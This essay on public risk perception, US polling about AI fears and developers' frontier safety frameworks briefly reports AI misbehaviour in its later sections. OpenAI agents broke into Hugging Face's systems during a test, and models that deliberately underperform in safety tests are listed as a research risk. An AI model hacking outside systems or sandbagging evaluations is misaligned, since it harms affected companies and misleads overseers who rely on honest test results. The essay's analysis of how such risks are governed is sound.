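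When Wynne asked the farmers why they doubted the scientists, many talked about the secrecy that followed that fire. He didn't at first recognise this as an answer, but they were explaining that the authorities had misled them before, so they gave little weight to a confident statement about isotopes. Most kept these doubts out of media interviews because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and Starr's method would have counted that silence as acceptance.

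The restrictions covered about 9,000 farms across the United Kingdom at their peak and lasted 26 years. Nisbet describes how farmers began to help with the measurements and came to trust local scientists who were open about uncertainty, but never regained trust in central government. Even so, for two decades the farmers and the other groups consulted preferred to keep checking every animal from the restricted areas before sale or slaughter, partly to protect the reputation of upland lamb. New international guidance then led officials to assess the doses people would receive rather than the caesium level in the meat. Surveys in 2010 and 2011 indicated that without controls, the most exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the reference level. The government lifted the last restrictions in June 2012.

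Cumbria may also be an unusually favourable case for local knowledge. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of research modelled on Wynne's, describes local people who struggled with the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. The hill farmers had specialist skills that bore directly on the official advice, which people living near a chemical works may not have.

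### The case against regulating by fear

Sunstein, a legal scholar, wrote his essay as a review of Slovic's collected papers. He praised the research but thought it undermined Slovic's respect for public judgement. His main evidence was the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. For instance, people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and let it lapse as their memories fade. The shortcut often works, since the past is a fair guide to the future, but it misleads people when news coverage makes some deaths much more memorable than others.

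In one of Slovic's studies, researchers told people that road accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. Participants overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. People also tend to believe, wrongly, that homicide kills more Americans than suicide. These are factual errors, even if risk involves more than the number of deaths.

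Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that fear can also make people overlook probability. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance, an increase of less than half. When the risk was losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance.

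Such errors can spread because talking about vivid dangers makes them more vivid, which prompts more talk. Sunstein criticises Slovic for neglecting this effect. Officials use the same mental shortcuts as the public, and elected officials also respond to alarmed voters. If they spend money on a small but frightening risk, they can't use it to reduce a larger one that causes less alarm. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham tried to measure how many more deaths better spending could prevent. They examined 185 American measures that cost about $21 billion a year and prevented about 57,000 early deaths. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have prevented about 60,000 more.

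That is a serious argument for expert priorities, because the people who die for lack of a cheaper safeguard have interests too, even if nobody can identify who they are. But the calculation cannot show how much of the waste came from public fear, since lobbying, old laws and divided budgets can also misdirect money. The calculation also assumes that preventing deaths is the only aim, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

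Sunstein then recommended giving more authority to experts who are insulated from politics and who compare costs with benefits, but his essay includes an example that complicates this proposal. At a 1994 Senate hearing on Stephen Breyer's nomination to the Supreme Court, Senator Joseph Biden said that Americans knew coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors did and feared reactors more anyway. He thought it elitist to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values. If Biden was right about what people knew, giving them correct figures would not have changed which risk they feared more.

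### Values or blunders?

Sunstein developed his argument into a 2005 book, also called *Laws of Fear*. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied that he had overlooked cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's view of how society should work. Someone who thinks large companies have too much power may readily believe a report that a factory is dangerous, while someone who prizes free enterprise may dismiss it as scaremongering. Mental shortcuts that everyone shares don't easily explain this difference.

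Kahan and colleagues argue that their theory better explains differences between individuals, disagreements among experts and the intensity of political conflict over risk. If they are right that public fears express ideas about a good society, leaving decisions to expert cost-benefit analysis removes those ideas from the law along with the public's errors. They still saw a possible defence of Sunstein's plan, because keeping such ideas out of regulation might spare a country a bitter fight over whose way of life the law endorses.

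Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that cultural cognition results from bounded rationality, meaning the limits on people's information, time and reasoning. People pick up beliefs from those around them, and those beliefs can be false. He argued that a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied that worldviews shape experts' assessments as well as the public's, and that people who are truly committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss the public's perceptions as failures of reasoning.

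Sunstein has the stronger argument about facts. If someone's politics lead them to overestimate deaths from reactors tenfold, explaining the source of the error does not make the estimate more accurate. But Kahan and Slovic are more convincing about institutions, because if experts' worldviews also colour their assessments, insulating experts from voters protects those worldviews too.

One test of whether a ranking reflects people's values or a mistake is to give them the correct figures and see whether they change it. If they do, the original ranking rested on a mistake. If they accept the figures and keep their ranking, they probably care about something the figures leave out. The test fails when people don't believe whoever supplies the figures, as in Cumbria.

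### Three kinds of disagreement

A dispute about risk can therefore involve facts, values and trust, and evidence does a different job in each.

Some questions are factual, such as whether homicide kills more people than suicide, how caesium behaves in peat, and whether fenced sheep lose condition. Their answers don't depend on a vote or on anyone's professional qualifications. Evidence can settle them, though it may take years, and the person who has the evidence may be a farmer.

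People who agree about the facts can still disagree about which harms matter. A League member and a risk assessor might both expect few deaths from nuclear power in an ordinary year, while only the League member gives extra weight to harm that is imposed, unfairly shared or likely to strike thousands at once. Some people will change their minds when they see evidence of the downsides of each priority, including additional deaths, but that evidence cannot show that an imposed death should count the same as a voluntary one.

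Trust is a judgement about whether the people who control the hazard will run the plant properly, report accidents and admit mistakes. Wynne lists the criteria that lay people used to judge experts in Cumbria, including whether the experts' predictions came true, whether they used other people's knowledge and admitted errors, and whom they worked for. Most of these can be checked, so a government or company can earn or lose trust on the evidence. But a good record does not guarantee good conduct in future, and people who depend on an institution they cannot influence have reason to be more cautious than people who can stop dealing with it.

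Officials waste effort when they treat a disagreement about values as one about facts. More isotope data would not have reassured a farmer whose complaint was about how officials handled the 1957 Windscale fire. But an agency that treats every fear as a value judgment may leave people worrying about tornadoes while they ignore the symptoms of a stroke.

### How much of this carries over to AI?

Sunstein's argument is strongest where somebody has counted the deaths, and some harms from AI are common enough to count. In the call-centre example, one year of honest records would show whether the AI agent missed fewer urgent safety reports than the human staff had. If it did, customers who feared the agent because of a single news story would have good reason to reconsider.

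Experts' track records can hardly show whose estimates of catastrophic risk are better. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. The first expert gave that outcome a 99.9 percent chance and the second gave it 90 percent, so the observer's confidence in the first should rise from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. A catastrophe would favour the second expert by 100 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to prevent it. Tests of what AI systems can do, and of how well safeguards work, provide better evidence because they bear on separate steps on the path to harm.

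The estimates from the forecasting tournaments and the Delphi panel were this far apart, although the two also defined catastrophe differently. When experts differ this much, "follow the experts" is poor advice to a regulator, because someone has to choose which experts to follow. The disagreement doesn't show that the public is right, either. The availability heuristic may have more influence where most examples come from films and headlines, and it could affect specialists too, since they also read headlines.

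The lesson from Cumbria applies best to AI systems already in use. Call-centre workers know that a frightened caller may report a gas leak by asking about a headache or a strange smell, and engineers who ignore these workers could repeat the bentonite mistake. But the workers have no comparable knowledge of whether an unreleased model could help someone design a weapon. The farmers' expertise also came from generations of experience with sheep, whereas nobody has worked with AI agents for long, and an update can change an agent's behaviour overnight.

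Dread and unfamiliarity probably matter for AI as well. An agent that an employer or supplier imposes is new to most people, difficult to inspect and largely outside their control. Slovic found that these qualities make a hazard seem riskier at any given death rate. Starr's reasoning is a poor guide here, because the fact that millions of people choose to use chatbots is weak evidence that they would accept an automated decision on their job or their gas supply.

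Trust matters more for AI than it did for radon, because the companies that build the most capable systems also hold much of the evidence about them and profit from their release. A customer who doubts a company's safety figures may know nothing about how the system works, but it is still sensible to ask who checked the figures.

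## What do people say worries them about AI?

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, about 8 in 10 US adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers from its effects. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. NORC questioned 2,140 people from 24 to 28 September 2026, as Boston 25 News reported. This poll and the others compared with it covered only the United States, so they cannot show what people elsewhere worry about.

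### Hacking, jobs and extinction

Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October and asked about specific dangers of AI. The poll had a margin of error of 2 percentage points. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each danger as AI grows.

| Possible result | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
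|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Over half | Over half | Over half |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | Over half | Over half | Over half |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Most Republicans saw a high risk of widespread job losses, but only about a third saw a high risk of growing inequality. People who agree that AI threatens jobs may therefore disagree about why the losses are bad and what the government should do for the people affected.

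Other polls also find that most people expect job losses. In a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Only 5 percent expected more. Pew didn't ask how bad the losses would be or who would bear them, so these answers are forecasts and not quite worries.

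People worry more about what AI will do to society than to them personally. Quinnipiac University found in March that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed people feared it would make their own job obsolete, according to TechSpot. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), about 40 percent considered generative AI (systems that produce content such as text or images) very or extremely risky for society, and 23 percent considered it that risky for themselves. These answers can be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, most workers would keep theirs and the country would still have a serious problem. But some people may also find it easier to imagine someone else losing a job than losing their own.

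### Three meanings of control

The phrase "human control" does not specify which humans have control, or over what. People who use it may be worried about a machine that nobody can stop, about losing the power to make their own decisions, or about the companies that own the machines.

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, voters from both parties wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under human control. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

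People can lose control over their own decisions even when a machine does exactly what its operator wants. ABC's question about deciding without AI concerns dependence. Someone who always asks a chatbot may get worse at weighing a choice alone. People lose control in a different way when they are subject to a machine's decisions. TechSpot reports that 80 percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

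In the same poll, 81 percent of respondents said they would prefer to rely on both an AI tool and a person to read medical scans, even if the tool had proved more accurate than a person (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Another 14 percent would choose a human alone, and 3 percent AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributed this to a lack of trust in AI. People may also want somebody they can question and hold responsible. Relying on both could harm patients if doctors overrule correct readings, but it would be more accurate than relying on either alone if the doctor and the tool catch each other's mistakes.

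Worries about control over AI companies concern who owns AI, who profits from it and who can hold the companies accountable for its effects. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Four months earlier, CBS News and YouGov had asked 2,064 adults why these companies encourage people to use AI. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also named scientific and medical progress and making tasks simpler, so some people must have seen both selfish and helpful motives.

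People can distrust AI companies and still trust experts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), another advocacy group, asked Americans who should determine the development of advanced AI. Their top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, ahead of the companies that develop it. But many people who want the government to act doubt that it will act effectively. In the May CBS poll, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI.

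Fixing one loss of control can leave the others in place. Suppose the energy supplier's AI call-centre agent follows every instruction and stops as soon as a manager tells it to. The supplier fully controls the agent, but a customer may still be unable to challenge a bill, and the union still has no say in who loses a job. The union's position could even get worse, because the company would no longer depend on staff who might refuse an instruction. The 8 in 10 people who want AI "under human control" may therefore not all want the same safeguard.

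### How the question shapes the answer

Polls on extinction give very different figures, largely because their questions differ. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports one such poll, by the magazine The Argument.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | They were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% |
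| ABC News | 9–13 October | There was a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could be very concerned about it, call it a high risk and still say it is unlikely. That person would count towards the first two figures but not the third. Wording may not explain the whole gap, though, because The Argument polled registered voters rather than all adults, and polled them before the summer's AI incidents.

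A rating of "high risk" can reflect how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Two people who both expect a 5 percent chance of extinction may answer differently because one considers 5 percent high for something so bad. That same person may call a 5 percent chance of widespread job losses low. The 73 percent for hacking is also not the public's estimate of how likely hacking is. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems during a test that summer, before the poll, so respondents may have been judging how often hacking would recur or how much damage it would do. The "high risk" label also seems to cover more than one answer, since iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the same poll, describes the answers as "high or very high" risk.

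Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. In April, registered voters chose the Democrats over the Republicans by 51 to 46 percent when asked which party would better handle AI, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. When Ipsos let people say "neither" in October, 49 percent did, while 26 percent chose the Democrats and 19 percent the Republicans. The six months between the polls don't explain the difference, because about half also trusted neither party in ABC's April poll, according to The Pulse of NH, a local outlet that carried ABC's full report. Without a "neither" option, the public looks evenly divided between the parties rather than distrustful of both.

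A poll can also measure only the worries it asks about. Chapman University has surveyed Americans about their fears for years, but it first included questions specifically about AI in April 2026. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that two of the AI fears entered the top ten. AI's harm to the political process ranked third, with 51.9 percent of the 1,221 respondents afraid or very afraid of it, and its harm to the economy ranked seventh, with 49.7 percent. Many people may have had these fears a year earlier, when the survey didn't ask about them. Privacy was not among the five risks that ABC reported, but it was the greatest concern in the Fox poll, where 63 percent of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56 percent thought it hurt job creation.

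Even a frightening poll answer may be a poor guide to what people want from politicians. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. They may not have meant their answer literally, may have had more immediate problems, or may have thought that nothing could be done. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

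After weeks of news about warnings from AI companies, about twice as many people in ABC's poll saw a high risk of widespread job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. Overall, fear of extinction has not replaced more ordinary worries. These totals cannot show whether the warnings made anyone care less about jobs, which would require comparing people who had read the warnings with similar people who had not.

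### Slow down, but don't stop

When polls ask about each goal separately, people can easily support goals that conflict. A CBS and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, shows some of these conflicts. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. But most also thought that the country had to develop AI faster than China, and that AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Respondents wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

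The United States can slow down and stay ahead of China only if China also slows down or the American lead is large enough to absorb the delay. The earlier poll doesn't show which goal people would give up if they had to. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over the four days to 20 September, came closer to measuring this. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 percent thought it more important for the United States to stay ahead. That is strong support for putting safety first, but the question didn't describe what falling behind might involve.

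Support for stopping AI development also depends on how a poll defines stopping. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent thought companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. This may be consistent with the CBS finding, because temporarily halting the most powerful systems is a much smaller step than giving up AI. The Future of Life Institute found that nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. Those shares total well over 100 percent, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. A government could not follow both policies at once, and would still have to decide what counts as proof of safety.

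### Data centres

AI data centres are a more immediate concern. Birnbaum reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that 65 percent of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed having one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In October, ABC's poll found that 66 percent opposed new data centres nationwide and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. Among Republicans, 58 percent opposed a local data centre, although President Trump strongly supported building them.

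Different polls use different questions, so comparing them is a poor way to measure change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) repeated its own survey and found that opposition to local data centres had risen 12 points in four months, reaching 61 percent of the 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years stayed at about 39 percent. Many people seem to have turned against local data centres without changing their minds about AI. An assessment that treats their opposition as a general fear of AI would miss their complaints about bills, water and noise.

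### Failures that people see and miss

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people about concrete cases rather than broad dangers. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), they wrote 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, many based on reported incidents. In one, a user asks for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and Waso suggests a cereal that contains nuts. In another, a user asks for fun places to visit nearby and receives a real person's name and contact details. The researchers randomly assigned scenarios to 960 Americans and asked what had gone wrong, what harm might follow and who should deal with it.

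Participants readily recognised failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as hallucinations (confident but false statements). They were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, when a developer collects data or decides how to release a system. In one scenario, for example, Waso reproduces long passages from a paywalled news article. A user could welcome the answer as helpful without asking how the developer obtained the article. Even so, participants described a wide range of risks across the situations, which is evidence against earlier research suggesting that people know of only a few.

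Whether people "missed" a failure depends on how the researchers classified it. The researchers took their 12 types of failure from an existing classification and asked eight specialists to check which type each scenario showed. They moved two scenarios to other categories as a result, so even the researchers could misjudge a case. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, who may use AI more than most people do. They also left out the resources that AI consumes, because this problem rarely shows up in a single conversation, so someone worried about a data centre's water use would have had no scenario in which to point it out.

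## How do AI developers decide which risks count and how much risk is acceptable?

Most Americans want AI kept under control, but for the most capable models, mainly the developers decide what that requires. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. They also acknowledged that trusted outsiders should have input into those thresholds (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

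The resulting documents, called frontier safety frameworks, describe which severe risks a company tracks and when and how it acts on them. Twelve companies had published one when Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026). Laws in the European Union and California now refer to these documents.

### From a danger to a decision

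OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. For each, staff write a threat model, which explains how the capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

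Staff then choose capability thresholds that tests can detect. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "High" if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release and strict security during development to prevent theft. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework required it to halt further development until it had.

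An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the threat models and recommends safeguards. The company's top management accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. No regulator, union or representative of the public has a vote.

The Critical rule first applied in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. These included new monitoring, which added about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. AFP reported that the company began releasing Astra on 3 September. The framework influenced OpenAI's actions, but OpenAI had also defined "Critical", judged that Astra met the definition, chosen the safeguards and decided that they were good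 enough.

### Why slow harms drop out

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it passes five tests:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of a model can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: people could not already cause it, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
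- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI does not explain why the dangers it leaves out fail these tests. Applying the tests to three examples suggests some reasons.

| Test | Attack on a power grid | Ten million lost jobs | Power held by a few AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
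| Measurable | Largely: testers can set a model similar tasks | Partly: tests show which tasks a model can do, but employers decide whom to dismiss | Hardly: it depends on markets and laws as well as on the model |
| Severe | Yes | Yes: $300 billion a year if each worker earned $30,000 | Hard to express in deaths or dollars |
| Net new | Yes, if the model replaces rare skills | Doubtful: companies already automated and outsourced work | Doubtful: technology companies were already powerful |
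| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably not: losses build up, and governments can compensate people | Slow, but perhaps impossible to reverse |

The job losses are large enough to count as severe but could fail three of the other tests. Concentrated power is more likely to pass the last test, because a slow harm still qualifies if nobody can undo it. The Delphi panel rated both among the gravest risks, so experts must have some reason for leaving these harms out other than thinking them minor.

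The tests are sensible in that a threshold only works if the company can tell when a model has crossed it, and comparing a model with older tools shows how much danger it adds. A developer may also be able to correct a gradual harm after release, but it cannot recall a virus. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise leaves other risks to the company's wider safety practices.

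If a danger is outside the framework, the company has set no threshold at which it must act. Requiring dangers to be measurable can also keep untracked ones out of the framework, because companies pay for better tests of the dangers they already track. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of dangers that need more research, such as models that deliberately underperform in safety tests. None of the five entries on that list concerns work or the distribution of power.

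Companies also disagree about which risks belong in their main safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework tracks harmful manipulation. Both companies employ capable specialists, so technical knowledge alone does not determine which risks a framework covers.

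Developers can widen the list of risks and still set thresholds. Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley first drafted recommendations that covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After comments from people in universities, industry, civil society and government, they added other harms, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They warned that unmitigated workplace automation could cause widespread economic losses and worsen imbalances of power.

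### What counts as acceptable?

A capability threshold defines when a company should act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. That limit is called a risk tolerance. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not specify what probability of severe harm would be low enough.

Some companies put numbers on the harm itself. Stelling and colleagues quote a threshold from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse, which implies $10 million per death. OpenAI's definition of severe harm implies roughly $100 million per death or grave injury, while the Delphi panel's threshold for catastrophe implied $100,000 per death. Probably nobody meant to set a price on a life, but such scales can differ widely when each group of specialists writes its own.

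Google DeepMind's framework treats a model as acceptable if it stays below every capability threshold. If a model crosses a misuse threshold, the company may still release it after assessing that safeguards have reduced the risk "to an acceptable level". The framework lists what to consider, including how well the safeguards work and how often similar incidents have happened, but doesn't define an acceptable level. The company acknowledges that assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing, and that it is balancing safety with innovation.

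One of the listed considerations is what rival models can do. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model already gives attackers a 5 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, and a second, similar model would raise that to 5.2 percent. The second developer can call its extra 0.2 points acceptable, although nobody has decided that a 5.2 percent risk is acceptable to the people exposed to it. If every developer reasons this way, standards can fall without any company choosing a dangerous total level of risk. Stelling and colleagues report the response of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its competitors use weaker safeguards. This concern is reasonable, and it is a good argument for a common limit, which no single company can impose.

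### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent meant the framework didn't mention a practice, and 100 percent meant it met the highest possible standard. They then weighted the criteria by importance.

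The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent and Cohere came last with 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible demands cannot fully explain the low scores.

Nine of the 12 companies tracked two to four kinds of risk, and most did not explain their choice. Nine also scored 0 percent on looking for risks not yet identified. No company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost every company scored 0 percent for seeking outside guidance or public input on it. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for referring to relevant research and information from industry forums, neither of which involves the public.

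The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it wrote. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the public report on test results that its framework had promised. A framework can also get a high score for describing a process that works badly. And because Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, a company could have consulted the public without getting any credit if its framework didn't mention it.

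The assessors were not entirely detached either, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and the criteria come from an earlier SaferAI paper. But the assessors disclosed both facts and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so others can challenge them. The wording of a company's policy also matters. METR's independent comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development, but SaferAI gave none of the 12 companies it assessed more than 50 percent on this point, because the commitments were incomplete or left the company room to continue.

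### What changed in 2026

SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The amount of risk Anthropic will accept now depends more openly on what its rivals do. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic publicly explained the change at length, which at least allows outsiders to dispute its reasons.

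Google DeepMind first made some of its risk thresholds less specific, then added lower ones. Before September 2025, its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research. The September version referred only to "substantially accelerating" historical rates. It also stopped naming the internal councils that review decisions. Google DeepMind (2025) described the new definitions as sharper because they identified the threats that needed the strictest control. In April 2026 the company added a lower set of thresholds, which trigger a proportionate response to risks that are significant but not yet severe. They cover weapons of mass destruction, and AI research and misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety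 Framework v3.1*, an outside summary. The April changes make the company act earlier, but it still decides how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI kept its 2025 framework as the foundation of its policy and, in May 2026, published a separate document to show how its practices fit new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and Astra had approached the Critical threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and guards against misuse after release. These are ways to reduce risk, but they do not settle how much of it other people should have to bear.

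### Whose limit is it?

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind SaferAI's criteria, argues that regulators should set risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, because it is the level of risk that society is willing to accept. In American aviation, for example, the regulator set the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures, not the manufacturers.

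Engineers would then estimate how much damage a model with certain abilities could do, and calculate how strong its safeguards must be to keep the risk within the limit. Suppose an unprotected model would give attackers a 10 percent chance each year of causing a major blackout, and safeguards reduce that chance in proportion to the share of attacks they stop. The safeguards must stop 90 percent of attacks to meet a limit of 1 percent a year, and 99 percent to meet a limit of 0.1 percent. Safeguards that stop 95 percent would meet the first limit but not the second, and further testing of the safeguards can't show which limit is right.

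Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own risk tolerance, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A company that doesn't publish its tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but most outsiders can't tell what it is.

Aviation has long accident records and AI catastrophes have none, so a precise limit on AI risk could give false confidence in a rough estimate. Campos and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting limits tied to a described scenario, such as no more than a 10 percent chance a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. In their aviation example, an expert agency sets the limit, not a public vote. Such an agency is accountable to elected politicians, unlike a company, but ordinary people may have little more say in its numbers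 than in a company's.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of lowering standards that earlier industries had established. They call this "safety revisionism" and are mainly concerned with military AI. In safety engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The top grade on one established scale requires a safety function to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers use the term "safety case" for claims such as "not causing large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number, a specific use or a clear definition of catastrophe. They say talk of an arms race with China makes the lower standards look necessary.

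Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, but Starr's own method did not involve asking people what they would accept. They also dismiss concern about autonomous AI as speculative, a position that became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their charge is most convincing where a developer sells a general-purpose model for use in a weapon or a power station, since strict limits already apply there. An ordinary chatbot had no comparable limit to lower, so the complaint in that case is that nobody with public authority has set one.

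### What developers have asked the public

Developers have consulted the public, but mostly about how a chatbot should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans voted online on rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. The exercise produced 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a set of principles used in training, and trained an experimental model on it. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias in a standard test. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

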